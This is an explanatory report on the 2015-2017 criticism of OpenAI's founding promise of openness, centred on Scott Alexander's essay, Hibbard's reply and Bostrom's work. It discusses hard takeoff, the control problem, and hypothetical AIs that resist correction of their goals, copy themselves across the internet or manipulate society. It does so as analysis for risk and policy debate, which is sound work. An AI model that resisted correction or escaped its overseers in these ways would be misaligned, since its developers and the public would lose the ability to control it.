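# Early criticism of OpenAI's promise of openness, 2015 to 2017

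## What did OpenAI say about openness when it launched?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory whose founders promised to spread advanced AI widely, so that no single corporation would control it. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander published the fullest of the early objections to this promise on his site, Slate Star Codex. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom followed with an academic paper that circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2017. Both described ways that giving away powerful AI could make it more dangerous. How well their objections apply depends on what OpenAI had promised, which the founders described in more than one way.

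### The founding and the fear of Google

OpenAI (2015) announced its launch on 11 December 2015 in a short post signed by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, became research director. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman, Musk, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology firm Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm pledged a total of $1 billion. OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

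The $1 billion was an upper limit, and Musk had chosen the figure partly for effect. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Three weeks before the launch, Musk told them this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. In a post responding to Musk's lawsuit against it, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had actually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

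Besides Google's budget, the founders worried about its 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London laboratory that was trying to build general AI, meaning a system able to handle the whole range of tasks that people can. Their private emails, released through the lawsuit and later compiled by a reader as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show this worry as early as May 2015. Altman wrote to Musk that month that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

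Musk later gave a more personal explanation, testifying in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He was a plaintiff recalling a conversation from eleven years earlier. The jury rejected his claims the next month because he had filed them too late, and did not rule on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The emails are better evidence because they were written before the lawsuit, and they support the general point that the founders feared one company would develop advanced AI first and keep it to itself.

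### The announcement and the interview

On sharing, the launch post is brief. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and it had code in mind as well as papers and blog posts. Patents, if there were any, "will be shared with the world". The laboratory would collaborate freely with other institutions and expected to work with companies too. Only the sentence on patents is a flat promise. Encouragement leaves the decision with the researcher, or with the researcher's manager, and Brockman and Sutskever set no deadline for publication and named no kind of result that OpenAI would always release. (The certificate of incorporation has a wording of its own.)

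Near the top of the post, OpenAI stated the more general principle that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and should be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, reprinted the announcement the same day. In that copy, which Conn posted as *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the sentence ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same ending, taken from OpenAI's website a day later. On OpenAI's page today the sentence ends "as possible", without the qualification about safety. Alexander, writing on 17 December, also quoted the shorter ending, so readers of his essay did not see the promise's one explicit limit. OpenAI may have changed the sentence within the week, or he may have trimmed it.

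Earlier drafts had gone further. On 8 December Musk sent Altman an opening that described the company's underlying philosophy as "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", and Altman's revision kept the phrase about dissemination. The published text instead says that AI "should be" widely distributed, which leaves open how that would happen and does not commit the laboratory to distributing its own work. Musk also told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Researchers like to publish, so a line encouraging them to do so was a recruiting offer as well as a principle.

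Altman spoke much more strongly in a joint interview with Musk, conducted by the journalist Steven Levy and published in the online magazine Backchannel at the launch. Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces the central exchanges, with cuts. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman answered that he expected it to, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone" rather than only by, say, Google. Open source means that the developer releases a program's code for anyone to use and change. Altman added that anything the group developed "will be available to everyone", though outsiders who adapted it would not have to share their versions.

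Altman promised considerably more in the interview than OpenAI did in the post. The post said researchers would be encouraged to publish, but Altman said everything would be available, even systems smarter than people, whose release would matter most. Some of the press read the stronger promise into the announcement too. Fortune (2015) told its readers on launch day that any advances would be made publicly available.

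In private the founders had planned for exceptions. When Altman sketched the project to Musk in June 2015, he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In a November email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he went further and proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' employment contracts refer to the rule. In his reply, Musk objected to the corporate structure and the pay, but not to the safety rule. Altman proposed this procedure for withholding work three weeks before he told Levy that all of it would be available to everyone. The closest the launch post came to disclosing the plan was the word "safely", which was easy to miss.

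### Why many AIs seemed safer than one

The founders argued for spreading AI on safety grounds. Altman believed nobody could stop its development, so the remaining question was who would control it. He told Levy he wanted to avoid a "single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He thought such an AI might go "off the rails" or a malicious person might get hold of it, and in either case nothing else would be strong enough to counter it.

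The founders concluded from this that there should be many AIs, controlled by many people. Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number, and that "We think probably many is good." Each AI would extend somebody's will, much as a tool does. Altman had told Musk in June that this "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. Altman told Levy that a non-profit suited the plan because it had no shareholders to enrich and so no commercial reason to keep the technology to itself.

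Levy asked Musk and Altman whether they would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that they had debated this quite a bit. Altman compared the situation to ordinary society, where most people are good and together they contain the few who are not. He said the same should hold if everyone had an AI, because the many AIs of decent people would work to stop the occasional bad actor. He granted that Dr. Evil would get an AI too, but argued that a world with a dangerous user among many equals is safer than a world with one supreme AI that such a user might take over.

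The analogy holds only if the AIs are roughly equal in power, because a crowd can't restrain a criminal who is vastly stronger than the crowd. Altman didn't state this condition in the exchange, but Brockman did in March 2016, when he wrote in draft answers for a fact-checker at Wired magazine that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers. The argument also requires the AIs to do what their owners want, since an AI that ignores a good owner is no help against Dr. Evil. In 2015 the founders offered wide distribution as a plausible bet for preventing a concentration of power, and Bostrom later examined whether it would work.

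### Four things "open" could mean

A good part of the later quarrel comes from the word itself, which the founders used for at least four practices.

The most familiar form of openness is publishing papers. A paper describes a method so that other specialists can check it and build on it, but they still need skill, data and computers to reproduce the result. In 2015, AI researchers at company laboratories and universities normally published their work this way, so they would have found little unusual in the launch post's promise to publish.

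Releasing code goes further, because it spares other people much of the work of rebuilding. But code is only part of what a user needs to run a system based on deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress OpenAI described in its post. Such a system learns from data by adjusting a large set of numbers, called "weights", and the code can't do what the system learned to do without them. Releasing the weights later became known as "open weights". Altman did not distinguish between releasing code and releasing weights in his answers to Levy, though "useable by everyone" would seem to require both if people were to run the system themselves.

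A company can also keep code and weights on its own machines and let the public use the product over the internet, free or for a fee. This gives the public wide access, but the company keeps the power to change the system, limit it or switch it off. OpenAI appealed to this sense of openness in 2024, when it cited a free version of its AI that hundreds of millions of people used.

Sharing the benefits of AI requires even less contact with the technology, since people could gain from cheaper goods or better medicine without ever using it. In the mission statement in its 2016 and 2017 filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI aimed to ensure that AI's "benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible", whereas its launch post described distributing AI itself. The mission statement also included a wish to share openly. On an undated early mission page, OpenAI was more specific about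 the means, listing papers at the leading conferences, open-source software tools, blog posts and, in the long term, formal processes for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds.

The argument depends on which sense of openness is meant. Published papers and code cannot be recalled, and the safety objections of 2015 to 2017 are mostly about that. A company can revoke access through its website, so those objections apply much less to that kind of openness. But the founders' own case for many AIs requires more than shared benefits, because cheap medicine does not give people an AI they can use to resist someone who misuses the technology. If OpenAI kept the only powerful system and shared the proceeds, however generously, it would be the single powerful entity that Altman said he wanted to avoid.

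Critics soon made finer distinctions than the founders had. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) covers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. By default, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean the prompt public release of all relevant source code and the free publication of algorithms and scientific ideas. The word has that meaning in the rest of this report unless another is specified. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, likewise asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, a distinction that the phrase "available to everyone" does not allow.

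### The ideas behind the criticism

Most of the critics drew on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose ideas were already in public circulation when OpenAI launched. In *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, Lashinsky (2015) discussed the new laboratory alongside a talk Bostrom had given in March about keeping a "superintelligent genie" in its bottle, and AI researcher Oren Etzioni's reply that AI would empower people rather than exterminate them.

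A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. The AI systems of 2015 were far from this. In its report on the launch, MIT Technology Review wrote that even a toddler's level of intelligence would require much more than current methods. OpenAI called existing systems impressive but narrow, and said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. The dispute was therefore about a policy for future AI, adopted before anyone could say how AI would develop.

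A hard takeoff is a very fast jump from weak AI to superintelligence, leaving little time to react. This could happen, for example, if an AI became good enough at programming to improve its own design, and the improved version then did the same. In Alexander's deliberately extreme example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun. In a slow takeoff, many developers would have time to reach similar levels, which would make the rough equality that Brockman counted on much easier to achieve.

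The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. Programmers already face a mild form of it, since computers follow instructions even when the programmer meant something else. Alexander's example is Google Maps, which still occasionally sent drivers towards a cliff after years of work and tens of millions of users. Google can fix a map, but an AI more capable than its makers might understand that they had intended something different, still act on the goal it had, and prevent them from correcting it. Testing a weak version is only limited reassurance, because a stronger one has more ways to cause trouble.

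OpenAI's founders acknowledged both dangers in the launch post, writing that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". Their answer to the question about Dr. Evil addressed the danger of incorrect use.

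## Why did Scott Alexander think open AI would be dangerous?

Alexander feared that someone would build an AI that nobody could control, and he thought openness made this more likely because careless developers could build on the work of careful ones. He believed OpenAI's founders had answered the wrong question. In *Should AI Be Open?*, posted six days after the launch, he complained that Levy, Musk and Altman kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, "as if it were a microwave or something". If Dr. Evil managed to use one, Alexander wrote, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody had learned to control such a thing.

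Two versions of the essay survive, and they differ on an important point. Quotations are from the current Slate Star Codex page unless attributed to the older copy.

### The bomb made from car parts

Alexander begins with a story inspired by H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which foresaw atomic bombs. He imagines a group of rich and learned people in 1920 who fear that the first nation to get the bomb will rule the world. They fund research and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is so scarce that one country could corner the supply. This frightens them more, so their physicists find a design that needs no uranium. Anyone can build it from the parts of a Model T, Ford's cheap mass-market car, but unless the builder gets it exactly right, it explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The group declares victory over atomic monopoly and sends instructions to every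 household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

In Alexander's scenario, people who don't want to hurt anyone can still make a fatal mistake. The usual worry about publishing dangerous knowledge is that terrorists and criminals will use it, and Altman expected a decent majority to contain such people. But that majority offers no protection when its own members can make the mistake.

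Alexander makes the same point about AI developers, replacing Dr. Evil with Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Since skipping the tests saves years, he "will win any fair fight". The hope had always been that the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, giving him an unfair advantage. But if Dr. Good's team works out the basic principles of AI and puts them on the internet while sensibly holding off on building a superintelligence, Dr. Amoral can download the findings and run them on his supercomputer without any testing.

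### The argument in steps

Alexander doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. An unsafe AI is quicker to build than a safe one.
2. If careful developers publish their findings, the least careful developer in the world can start from them.
3. There is a hard takeoff, which leaves no time to correct mistakes along the way.
4. Control is difficult, so an AI that nobody has tested thoroughly may well have the wrong goals and resist correction.

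If all four are true, openness makes it more likely that the first superintelligence will be one that nobody controls.

Alexander argues that an AI would resist changes to its goals, and he compares it to people. If aliens landed and told us that they had created us but had by mistake left out the desire to eat our children, we would refuse to let them add it. He expects a computer built around a fixed goal to resist, if anything, more strongly.

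In the race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, secrecy prevents disaster only if the careful developers' lead is longer than the time they need for testing. Suppose Dr. Good needs five years of testing and Dr. Amoral is seven years behind him. If Dr. Good keeps his findings secret, he finishes two years ahead. If he publishes, Dr. Amoral catches up almost at once and switches on his AI about five years before Dr. Good is ready. If Dr. Amoral is only three years behind, he wins whether or not Dr. Good publishes, and secrecy only delays the disaster by three years. If Dr. Amoral is already ahead, Dr. Good's papers may teach him little. Alexander hopes the careful developers will have a long enough lead, but by the end of the essay he has nearly given up that hope.

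### Four possible worlds

If the argument is right, openness carries a risk, but Alexander accepts that it also has a benefit, since it could keep anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. Which matters more depends on whether AI takes off quickly or slowly and whether it is easy or hard to control, which gives four possible scenarios.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
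| **Slow takeoff** | Many AIs of similar power appear. The main question is who controls them, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense. | Alexander does not discuss this case separately. He expects that people with enough time could adjust AIs until they cooperate. |
| **Fast takeoff** | Someone with an obedient AI could defeat the US military before the government reacts. Dr. Evil is a real danger, and publishing helps him. | Dr. Amoral starts a superintelligence from published work and nobody can correct it. Humanity may not survive. |

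Alexander accepts OpenAI's case if takeoff is slow and control is easy, though even then he thinks the benefit is small. He discusses a fast takeoff with easy control only late in the essay, when he considers whether anyone armed with AI could overpower a government. There he stops joking about Dr. Evil and says that "we shouldn't be giving him all our research".

Alexander skips the combination of slow takeoff and difficult control, where openness might improve safety. A reader called Daniel made this case in the comments under *Should AI Be Open?*. He argued that if today's AI is as smart as a flatworm, and OpenAI later shows publicly that an AI as smart as a rat is full of unexpected bugs, everyone will have good evidence for regulating the whole field, including private companies.

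Alexander replied that some failures appear only at human-level intelligence. Natural selection gave animals a sex drive, which reliably produced offspring in flatworms, rats and cows. It became unreliable when humans were clever enough to invent contraception, a problem that watching rats would not have revealed. Another commenter, Dirdle, added that a series of small, easily fixed bugs might make people overconfident.

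The contraception example shows that tests on weak systems can miss problems, so testing cannot guarantee safety. But Daniel had not claimed that it could. If even some control failures show up early, a laboratory that publishes them gives others a warning they would otherwise lack, and Alexander's reply does not refute that benefit.

### What changed between the two versions

Alexander's stated view of which world we live in differs between two versions of *Should AI Be Open?*. In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, he sets out the trade-off and then writes, "Unfortunately, I think we live in a different world", one where AI passes from below human intelligence to far above it very quickly and is very hard to control without preparation. At the same point on the Slate Star Codex page, he only asks what follows if progress is not slow or control is not easy.

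The Institute's copy is almost certainly the earlier text, though both pages have the same date. Early commenters on Slate Star Codex quoted words that now appear only in the Institute's copy. One of them, mister k, objected to the phrase "Most of the people thinking about AI risk believe". He compared it to defending the divinity of Christ by saying that people who study the Bible believe in it. The Slate Star Codex page also no longer includes a remark that hard takeoff and control problems are assumptions "that a lot of people think make sense". Criticism like mister k's may have prompted Alexander to cut both passages.

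Alexander also changed his quotation of Musk. In the older text, Musk "famously said" that AIs "are more dangerous than nukes"; in the present one, he said they are "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Alexander agrees with Musk and infers from the remark that AI probably should not be open source any more than nuclear weapons should. Adding "potentially" weakens this inference, since many technologies are potentially dangerous and few people would keep all of them secret.

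Other changes go the opposite way. In the older text, a hard takeoff makes OpenAI's strategy look "a lot more problematic", while in the present text the strategy "stops being useful". The premises and analogies are the same in both.

The change from assertion to question makes the essay easier to defend, because Alexander no longer has to show that takeoff would be fast and control hard. He only has to show a real chance of it, since a modest probability of extinction can outweigh a more likely but smaller harm. But he gives no figure for that chance, so a reader who thinks a hard takeoff is very unlikely can't tell how unlikely it would have to be for Alexander to accept OpenAI's plan.

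### The evolutionary case for a hard takeoff

Alexander takes a hard takeoff seriously mainly because something similar has happened before. By his count, it took evolution twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He invents a scale of animal intelligence on which nematode worms score 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99, the extinct species *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. On this scale, a gain of a tenth of a point took humans from often being eaten by lions to having to pass laws to save them from extinction.

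Alexander argues that evolution got from cow-level to human intelligence with crude tricks such as a larger brain. It went no further partly because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a limit computers don't have. So researchers might only need to discover enough principles to build an AI as smart as a cow. They could then reach human intelligence by setting the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by adding another zero. He compares this to the history of vehicles. It took people until the nineteenth century, in Britain, to build one as fast as a human, but only four more years to build one twice as fast.

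The scale of animal intelligence adds nothing to the argument, because Alexander chose the numbers himself. Someone who thought that human intelligence had required a great deal of new design could put chimpanzees at 50. The step from spears to nuclear weapons is also a doubtful example, because people with spears tens of thousands of years ago had brains much like ours but lacked the knowledge that later generations built up. A commenter called Gbdub similarly argued that intelligence became powerful through technology that many people improved over a very long time. An AI could learn from everything people have already written, so it might repeat the process far faster, but we can't tell how fast from human history.

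Gbdub also doubted that adding neurons would be enough. Blue whales have enormous brains but are less intelligent than humans, and a small dog is smarter than a cow. He pointed out that Alexander had told Daniel that rats and humans differ in kind, while the essay treats the difference between cows and humans as mostly one of size. The two claims are compatible if sheer size eventually produces new kinds of behaviour, which was a conjecture in 2015. Such an effect would be bad for safety, since developers could add size cheaply without knowing in advance what they would get.

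Three months after the essay, Bill Hibbard (2016) attacked the premise more systematically in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was defending a petition for openness about how AI works and what people use it for. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions could afford, and to use them fairly efficiently, because an inefficient system would not be first. A project that has already bought most of the available hardware and uses it well has little room for a sudden leap. He added that intelligence also depends on knowledge, which takes time to gain because it requires dealing with the outside world.

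His last argument on this point is that adding a zero to an AI's neuron count, though easy to type, could make the AI very expensive to run. Across mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of ten thousand, the network diameter, which is roughly the number of links a signal needs to cross the brain, stays at about 2.6 because neurons in larger brains have more connections. If AI works the same way, ten times as many neurons will need more than ten times as many connections.

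Hibbard's point about efficiency is the weakest of these. A team in a hurry might win with a wasteful design, and the AI could then become much more capable on the same machines by correcting the waste. His argument about knowledge is harder to answer, at least for knowledge that requires slow experiments. Alexander's evolutionary story gives a fair reason to doubt that AI will stop at human intelligence. It gives much less reason to expect the whole progression to take a month, and the claim that nobody will have time to correct mistakes depends on that speed.

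### Is a download enough?

The essay moves between publishing research and releasing a working program, which have different consequences. Dr. Amoral first downloads "the plans", which could mean research papers, but later he has "downloaded the program". Krakovna, whose 2016 post asked which parts of AI research should be open, thought papers and data were much safer to share than code. A reader who has only the paper often struggles to reproduce a neural network's results, because they depend on settings that are hard to tune and on the computers used. But Krakovna thought releasing all the code for a general AI would be "extremely unsafe", because anyone with enough computing power could run it and the program might copy itself across the internet.

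She proposed splitting the code so that a developer could publish the objective function, which specifies the system's goal, and withhold the part that achieves it. The public could then check the goal without being able to run the system. Alexander's second premise is therefore strongest for a complete, working program, which Altman had seemed to promise Levy. It is weaker for papers, though a rival several years behind would still save time by reading them.

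Alexander gives Dr. Amoral a supercomputer without explaining how he got it. A commenter called Ruben pointed out that publishing software to break strong encryption by trying every key does not let every amateur break it, because amateurs lack the machines. Sutskever noticed the same gap, and when he restated the argument to Musk and Altman, he described the villain as someone "with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the passage on his blog.

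This serious qualification undermines the Model T analogy. In Alexander's story the fatal step was the discovery of a bomb that needed no uranium. Computing power is to AI what uranium is to a bomb, and publishing code does not remove the need for it. Alexander feared "the most careless person in the world", but that person would also need a very large computer. Far fewer people own one, and governments can find them. Another commenter, Nebu, replied to Ruben that a single careless owner would be enough. He was right that the danger remains, but it comes from a handful of companies and states, some of which could do their own research without OpenAI's help.

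Alexander has since supported a plan that relies on this scarcity. The plan, which he partly wrote, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, and he presented it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly track the world's AI chips, of which the group thinks they could find 98.5 per cent, and inspect the data centres that hold them. Alexander says this could not work for ever, because AIs that now need a data centre the size of a city may later need only a university's computers, and then "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers". If so, the need for hardware only delays the problem he described in 2015, and his argument will become stronger as computing gets cheaper.

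### "So Google takes over the world? Fine."

Alexander's case against openness depends on concentrated power being less dangerous than what openness risks, so he responds to the fears about concentrated power one at a time. He answers the fear that one company will dominate AI software by pointing out that Microsoft once dominated computing, and terrified people, until Apple and Google overtook it. Others may fear that AI will make the rich richer, but he argues that software costs almost nothing to copy and that companies compete to give it away. If a company grows too powerful, he says, the government can break it up or regulate it.

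The remaining fear is that somebody with AI becomes stronger than the government. Alexander argues that if the person gains power slowly, the government will notice and act well before he can match it. If he gains power too quickly for the government to respond, then takeoff is fast, and in a fast takeoff nobody should spread the research. Alexander admits that a corporation might gain this power in secret and finds this "sort of scary". He would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google's Larry Page, but he thinks the difference matters far less than human extinction.

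The dilemma assumes that a government which notices the problem will remain free to act, and Hibbard thought it might not. He considered AI so complicated that it was "an ideal candidate for regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. He also thought the first few AIs would get further and further ahead of the rest, because their intelligence would earn money that could buy more intelligence. He most feared manipulation. Internet companies already earned their money by helping advertisers and politicians persuade people, and an AI that chats with everyone could do this so subtly that its owner would end up controlling the direction of society. A company could gain power this way slowly and in full view, without a fast takeoff or a battle with the army, and the government might still fail to stop it.

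Microsoft is also a poor guide, because it lost its dominance to firms that could hire equally good programmers. A company whose AI wrote software better than anyone a rival could hire would not have that weakness.

Alexander's other precedent is the period after 1945 when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he writes, the country "mostly failed to press its advantage", the Russians stole the designs, and "things are pretty okay". But the monopoly did little lasting harm partly because the secret got out and ended it within a few years, and the owner of a superintelligence might be able to keep the secret for good. If AI research instead leaks as easily as the bomb designs did, keeping it closed will give Dr. Good only a few years of testing.

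By 2026, Alexander was more worried about concentrated power. In *Introducing Plan A*, he says an uncontrolled burst of AI progress would probably lead to "oligarchy or extinction", and he describes the oligarchy as permanent. He could still think extinction is far worse, but he no longer dismisses the worry about Google having power over AI, and he is less confident that the benefits of openness are too small to matter.

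### Who checks Dr. Good?

Alexander defines Dr. Good as a person who understands the danger and will wait until his AI is safe. Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good "really is good", and he did not think humanity should trust its fate to any organisation that builds AI in secret. Outsiders may not know whether a closed laboratory is keeping its findings from someone like Dr. Amoral or is run by someone like him.

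Hibbard gave the example of Volkswagen, which had recently been caught lying about what its emissions software did, after trade secrecy had kept the lie hidden. He wanted the public to be as angry about large secret AI projects as Volkswagen's customers were about their cars, and he hoped that the best developers would refuse to work on such projects. He conceded that open source might help a Dr. Evil or a Dr. Amoral build a system in secret. But he thought governments could find the early systems and shut them down, because they would use so much computing power and interact so much with the world, and other AIs could help in the search.

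This works only if takeoff is slow, since a government needs time to find an illicit project and stop it. The Volkswagen case also supports less than Hibbard wanted, because inspectors could have caught the company by examining its software in confidence, without publishing it for rivals to use. Hibbard's better point is that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a laboratory is doing the testing that was supposed to justify the secrecy, a drawback Alexander did not account for.

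Hibbard agreed with OpenAI about openness but rejected its founders' prediction of many AIs. Musk and Altman hoped for that outcome, but he expected a world "shaped by a few large AIs". He thought openness would let the public monitor these AIs but would not give everyone an equally powerful one.

That August, Krakovna mentioned "a response" to Alexander in her survey of the debate, but the Future of Life Institute's copy of her post does not name the response's author. Hibbard's reply fits the description and the date, but other replies might too.

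### "An act of desperation"

Some readers thought Alexander had mistaken an ordinary laboratory for a revolutionary one. A commenter called quiot, who claimed to be an academic AI researcher and to know many of the people at OpenAI, expected it to do high-quality "run-of-the-mill research" such as recognising cats, translating languages and playing Atari games. Companies and universities already gave away much of their work, so one more laboratory doing so changed little. Nebu replied by citing what Altman had told Levy. Quiot was probably right about what OpenAI would do next, and an open program that played Atari was not dangerous. But Alexander was objecting to a policy of openness that the founders had said they would still follow when programs were smarter than people.

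Alexander was puzzled that OpenAI's founders had chosen openness, because Musk had warned about AI in stronger terms than almost anyone, and Alexander knew that others involved had read Bostrom. He hoped first that they knew something he did not, and second that they had made a simple mistake and would soon correct it. But after speaking to people in the field, he had the impression that competition was heating up and that various Dr. Amorals were moving faster than anyone had expected. Given this, he wrote, OpenAI looked "more like an act of desperation". A Dr. Good who was falling behind might gamble on openness because it could win him the help of academics and open-source programmers and let him do at least some safety research from a position near the front.

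This was a guess, but the founders' private emails support much of it, since they show alarm about Google and DeepMind. The emails fit less well with the idea that openness was purely a gamble, because Altman also told Musk privately that wide distribution seemed safest.

The guess also weakens the essay's argument. If the careless teams are already ahead, Dr. Good has no lead to protect through secrecy, and he gives up less by publishing than he did in the story of the two doctors. Alexander seems to have recognized this, because he does not condemn the strategy in the end. He hopes only that OpenAI's leaders will not neglect safety research and will "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

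Altman had proposed such a process to Musk the month before, in the rule requiring the board's consent for dangerous releases, but he had not made it public. Another of Alexander's readers, James Babcock, had seen a trace of the same caution in OpenAI's launch statement. He wrote in the comments that someone had quietly removed the word "safely" from the statement two days after it appeared, which fits the surviving copies. The only reason he could think of was that the researchers OpenAI wanted to hire disliked any mention of disaster.

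## What other objections did observers raise between 2015 and 2017?

Several specialists welcomed OpenAI in December 2015, though not always because of its openness. Critics often disagreed with Alexander as much as with OpenAI. Some thought publishing code would change very little, while others thought a new laboratory would make AI more dangerous whether or not it published.

### Why some specialists were pleased

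Bubeck (2015), in *On the spirit of NIPS 2015 and OpenAI*, was delighted by the money. A machine-learning theorist who had previously worked at Princeton, he pointed out that very few places in the world did only basic research on such a budget. The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics had begun with $100 million and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing with $60 million, and he thought both had greatly influenced their fields. OpenAI seemed to have at least ten times as much. (It didn't. Donors eventually gave the non-profit something like $135 million, which is close to the Perimeter Institute's budget.)

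Bubeck worried that all ten founding members worked on deep learning. He thought it "insane" to expect the existing understanding of deep networks to produce even very weak forms of AI. Researchers could build a system that did one task, for example, but they had no good theory of how to combine such systems so that each helped the others learn. Large companies were already funding deep learning for its practical results, so he wanted an institution with longer-term goals to back other approaches as well. If he was right about how much theory was missing, Alexander's careless developer would find little of use in OpenAI's papers for a long time.

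The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the control problem, also gave OpenAI a friendly reception. On launch day, its director wrote in *OpenAI and other news* (Soares, 2015) that he had been talking to Altman and Brockman as they assembled their team. He was optimistic that they would do safety research as well as make AI more capable. He quoted without comment their sentence about distributing AI broadly, with the word "safely" still at the end.

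In a note dated November 2021, Soares explained that he had struck out the optimistic sentence because it was misleading. He remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and writing only from the optimism. A six-year-old memory is weak evidence of his exact mix of feelings. But MIRI was hoping to collaborate with OpenAI and had good reason to be polite, so more people may have shared Alexander's doubts than the public reactions suggest.

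Ben Goertzel, by contrast, liked OpenAI because it was open. In his post *OpenAI*, which the blog Nuit Blanche (2015) listed among that December's reactions, he wrote that he had not always agreed with Musk about safety but that Musk had reached the right conclusion this time. He also hoped that OpenAI might one day put its resources into OpenCog, the open-source general AI project he had co-founded in 2008, so he was not impartial.

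His reasons were older than OpenAI, however. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They warned that outsiders might seize a secret project by force, its leaders might be or become corrupt, and a member might defect with the work. They also argued that openness would bring in more critics. Open-source programmers have a saying that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, meaning that a fault that baffles its author will be obvious to somebody else.

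Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists might adapt an open project. But they observed that knowledge of many dangerous technologies was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it, apparently because few people who join such groups can turn published science into working machines. They could not measure how much protection this gave, and they called their preference for openness an intuition.

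The observation about terrorists is a fair answer to the worry about Dr. Evil, but it doesn't address Dr. Amoral, a capable engineer who means no harm. The argument about eyeballs is also weaker for deep learning than for ordinary software, because a trained network's behaviour depends on a huge number of weights that a volunteer can't check line by line. Goertzel still argues in a later essay, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, that open and decentralised development is the best way to avoid disaster.

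### A recipe without ingredients

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, called OpenAI's plan to publish code and papers admirable but doubted that it would spread the benefits of AI very far. His Guardian article, *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), appeared three days after the launch announcement. He had been general chair of that year's NIPS, the research conference that OpenAI timed its launch to coincide with.

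His objection follows from how most machine learning worked at the time. To build a program that recognised cats, researchers collected many photographs that people had labelled as showing a cat or not. The program started with arbitrary weights and guessed. A training procedure measured its errors, adjusted the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeated this many times. Researchers did not write the rules for identifying a cat. If there were too few photographs, the program might memorise them and fail on new ones. If all the cats were indoors, it might miss a cat in a field. Two laboratories with identical code but different photographs could therefore end up with very different programs.

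Lawrence compared code to a recipe, data to the ingredients, and the huge computing centres run by Google and Facebook to ovens. He said academics had come up with the ideas behind the recent advances, but progress had been waiting for data and computers. So he wanted to know where OpenAI would get its data. He also thought an infrastructure for sharing data, which he likened to a farmers' market, might prove much harder to build than one for sharing code.

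Lawrence's and Alexander's objections can't both hold for the same release, because a careless person who lacks either data or a supercomputer can't do much with published code. The people who gain most from the code already have the data and the machines, and in 2015 they included Google and Facebook. OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent a single corporation from controlling AI, but publishing only algorithms would have helped the corporations they feared at least as much as the public.

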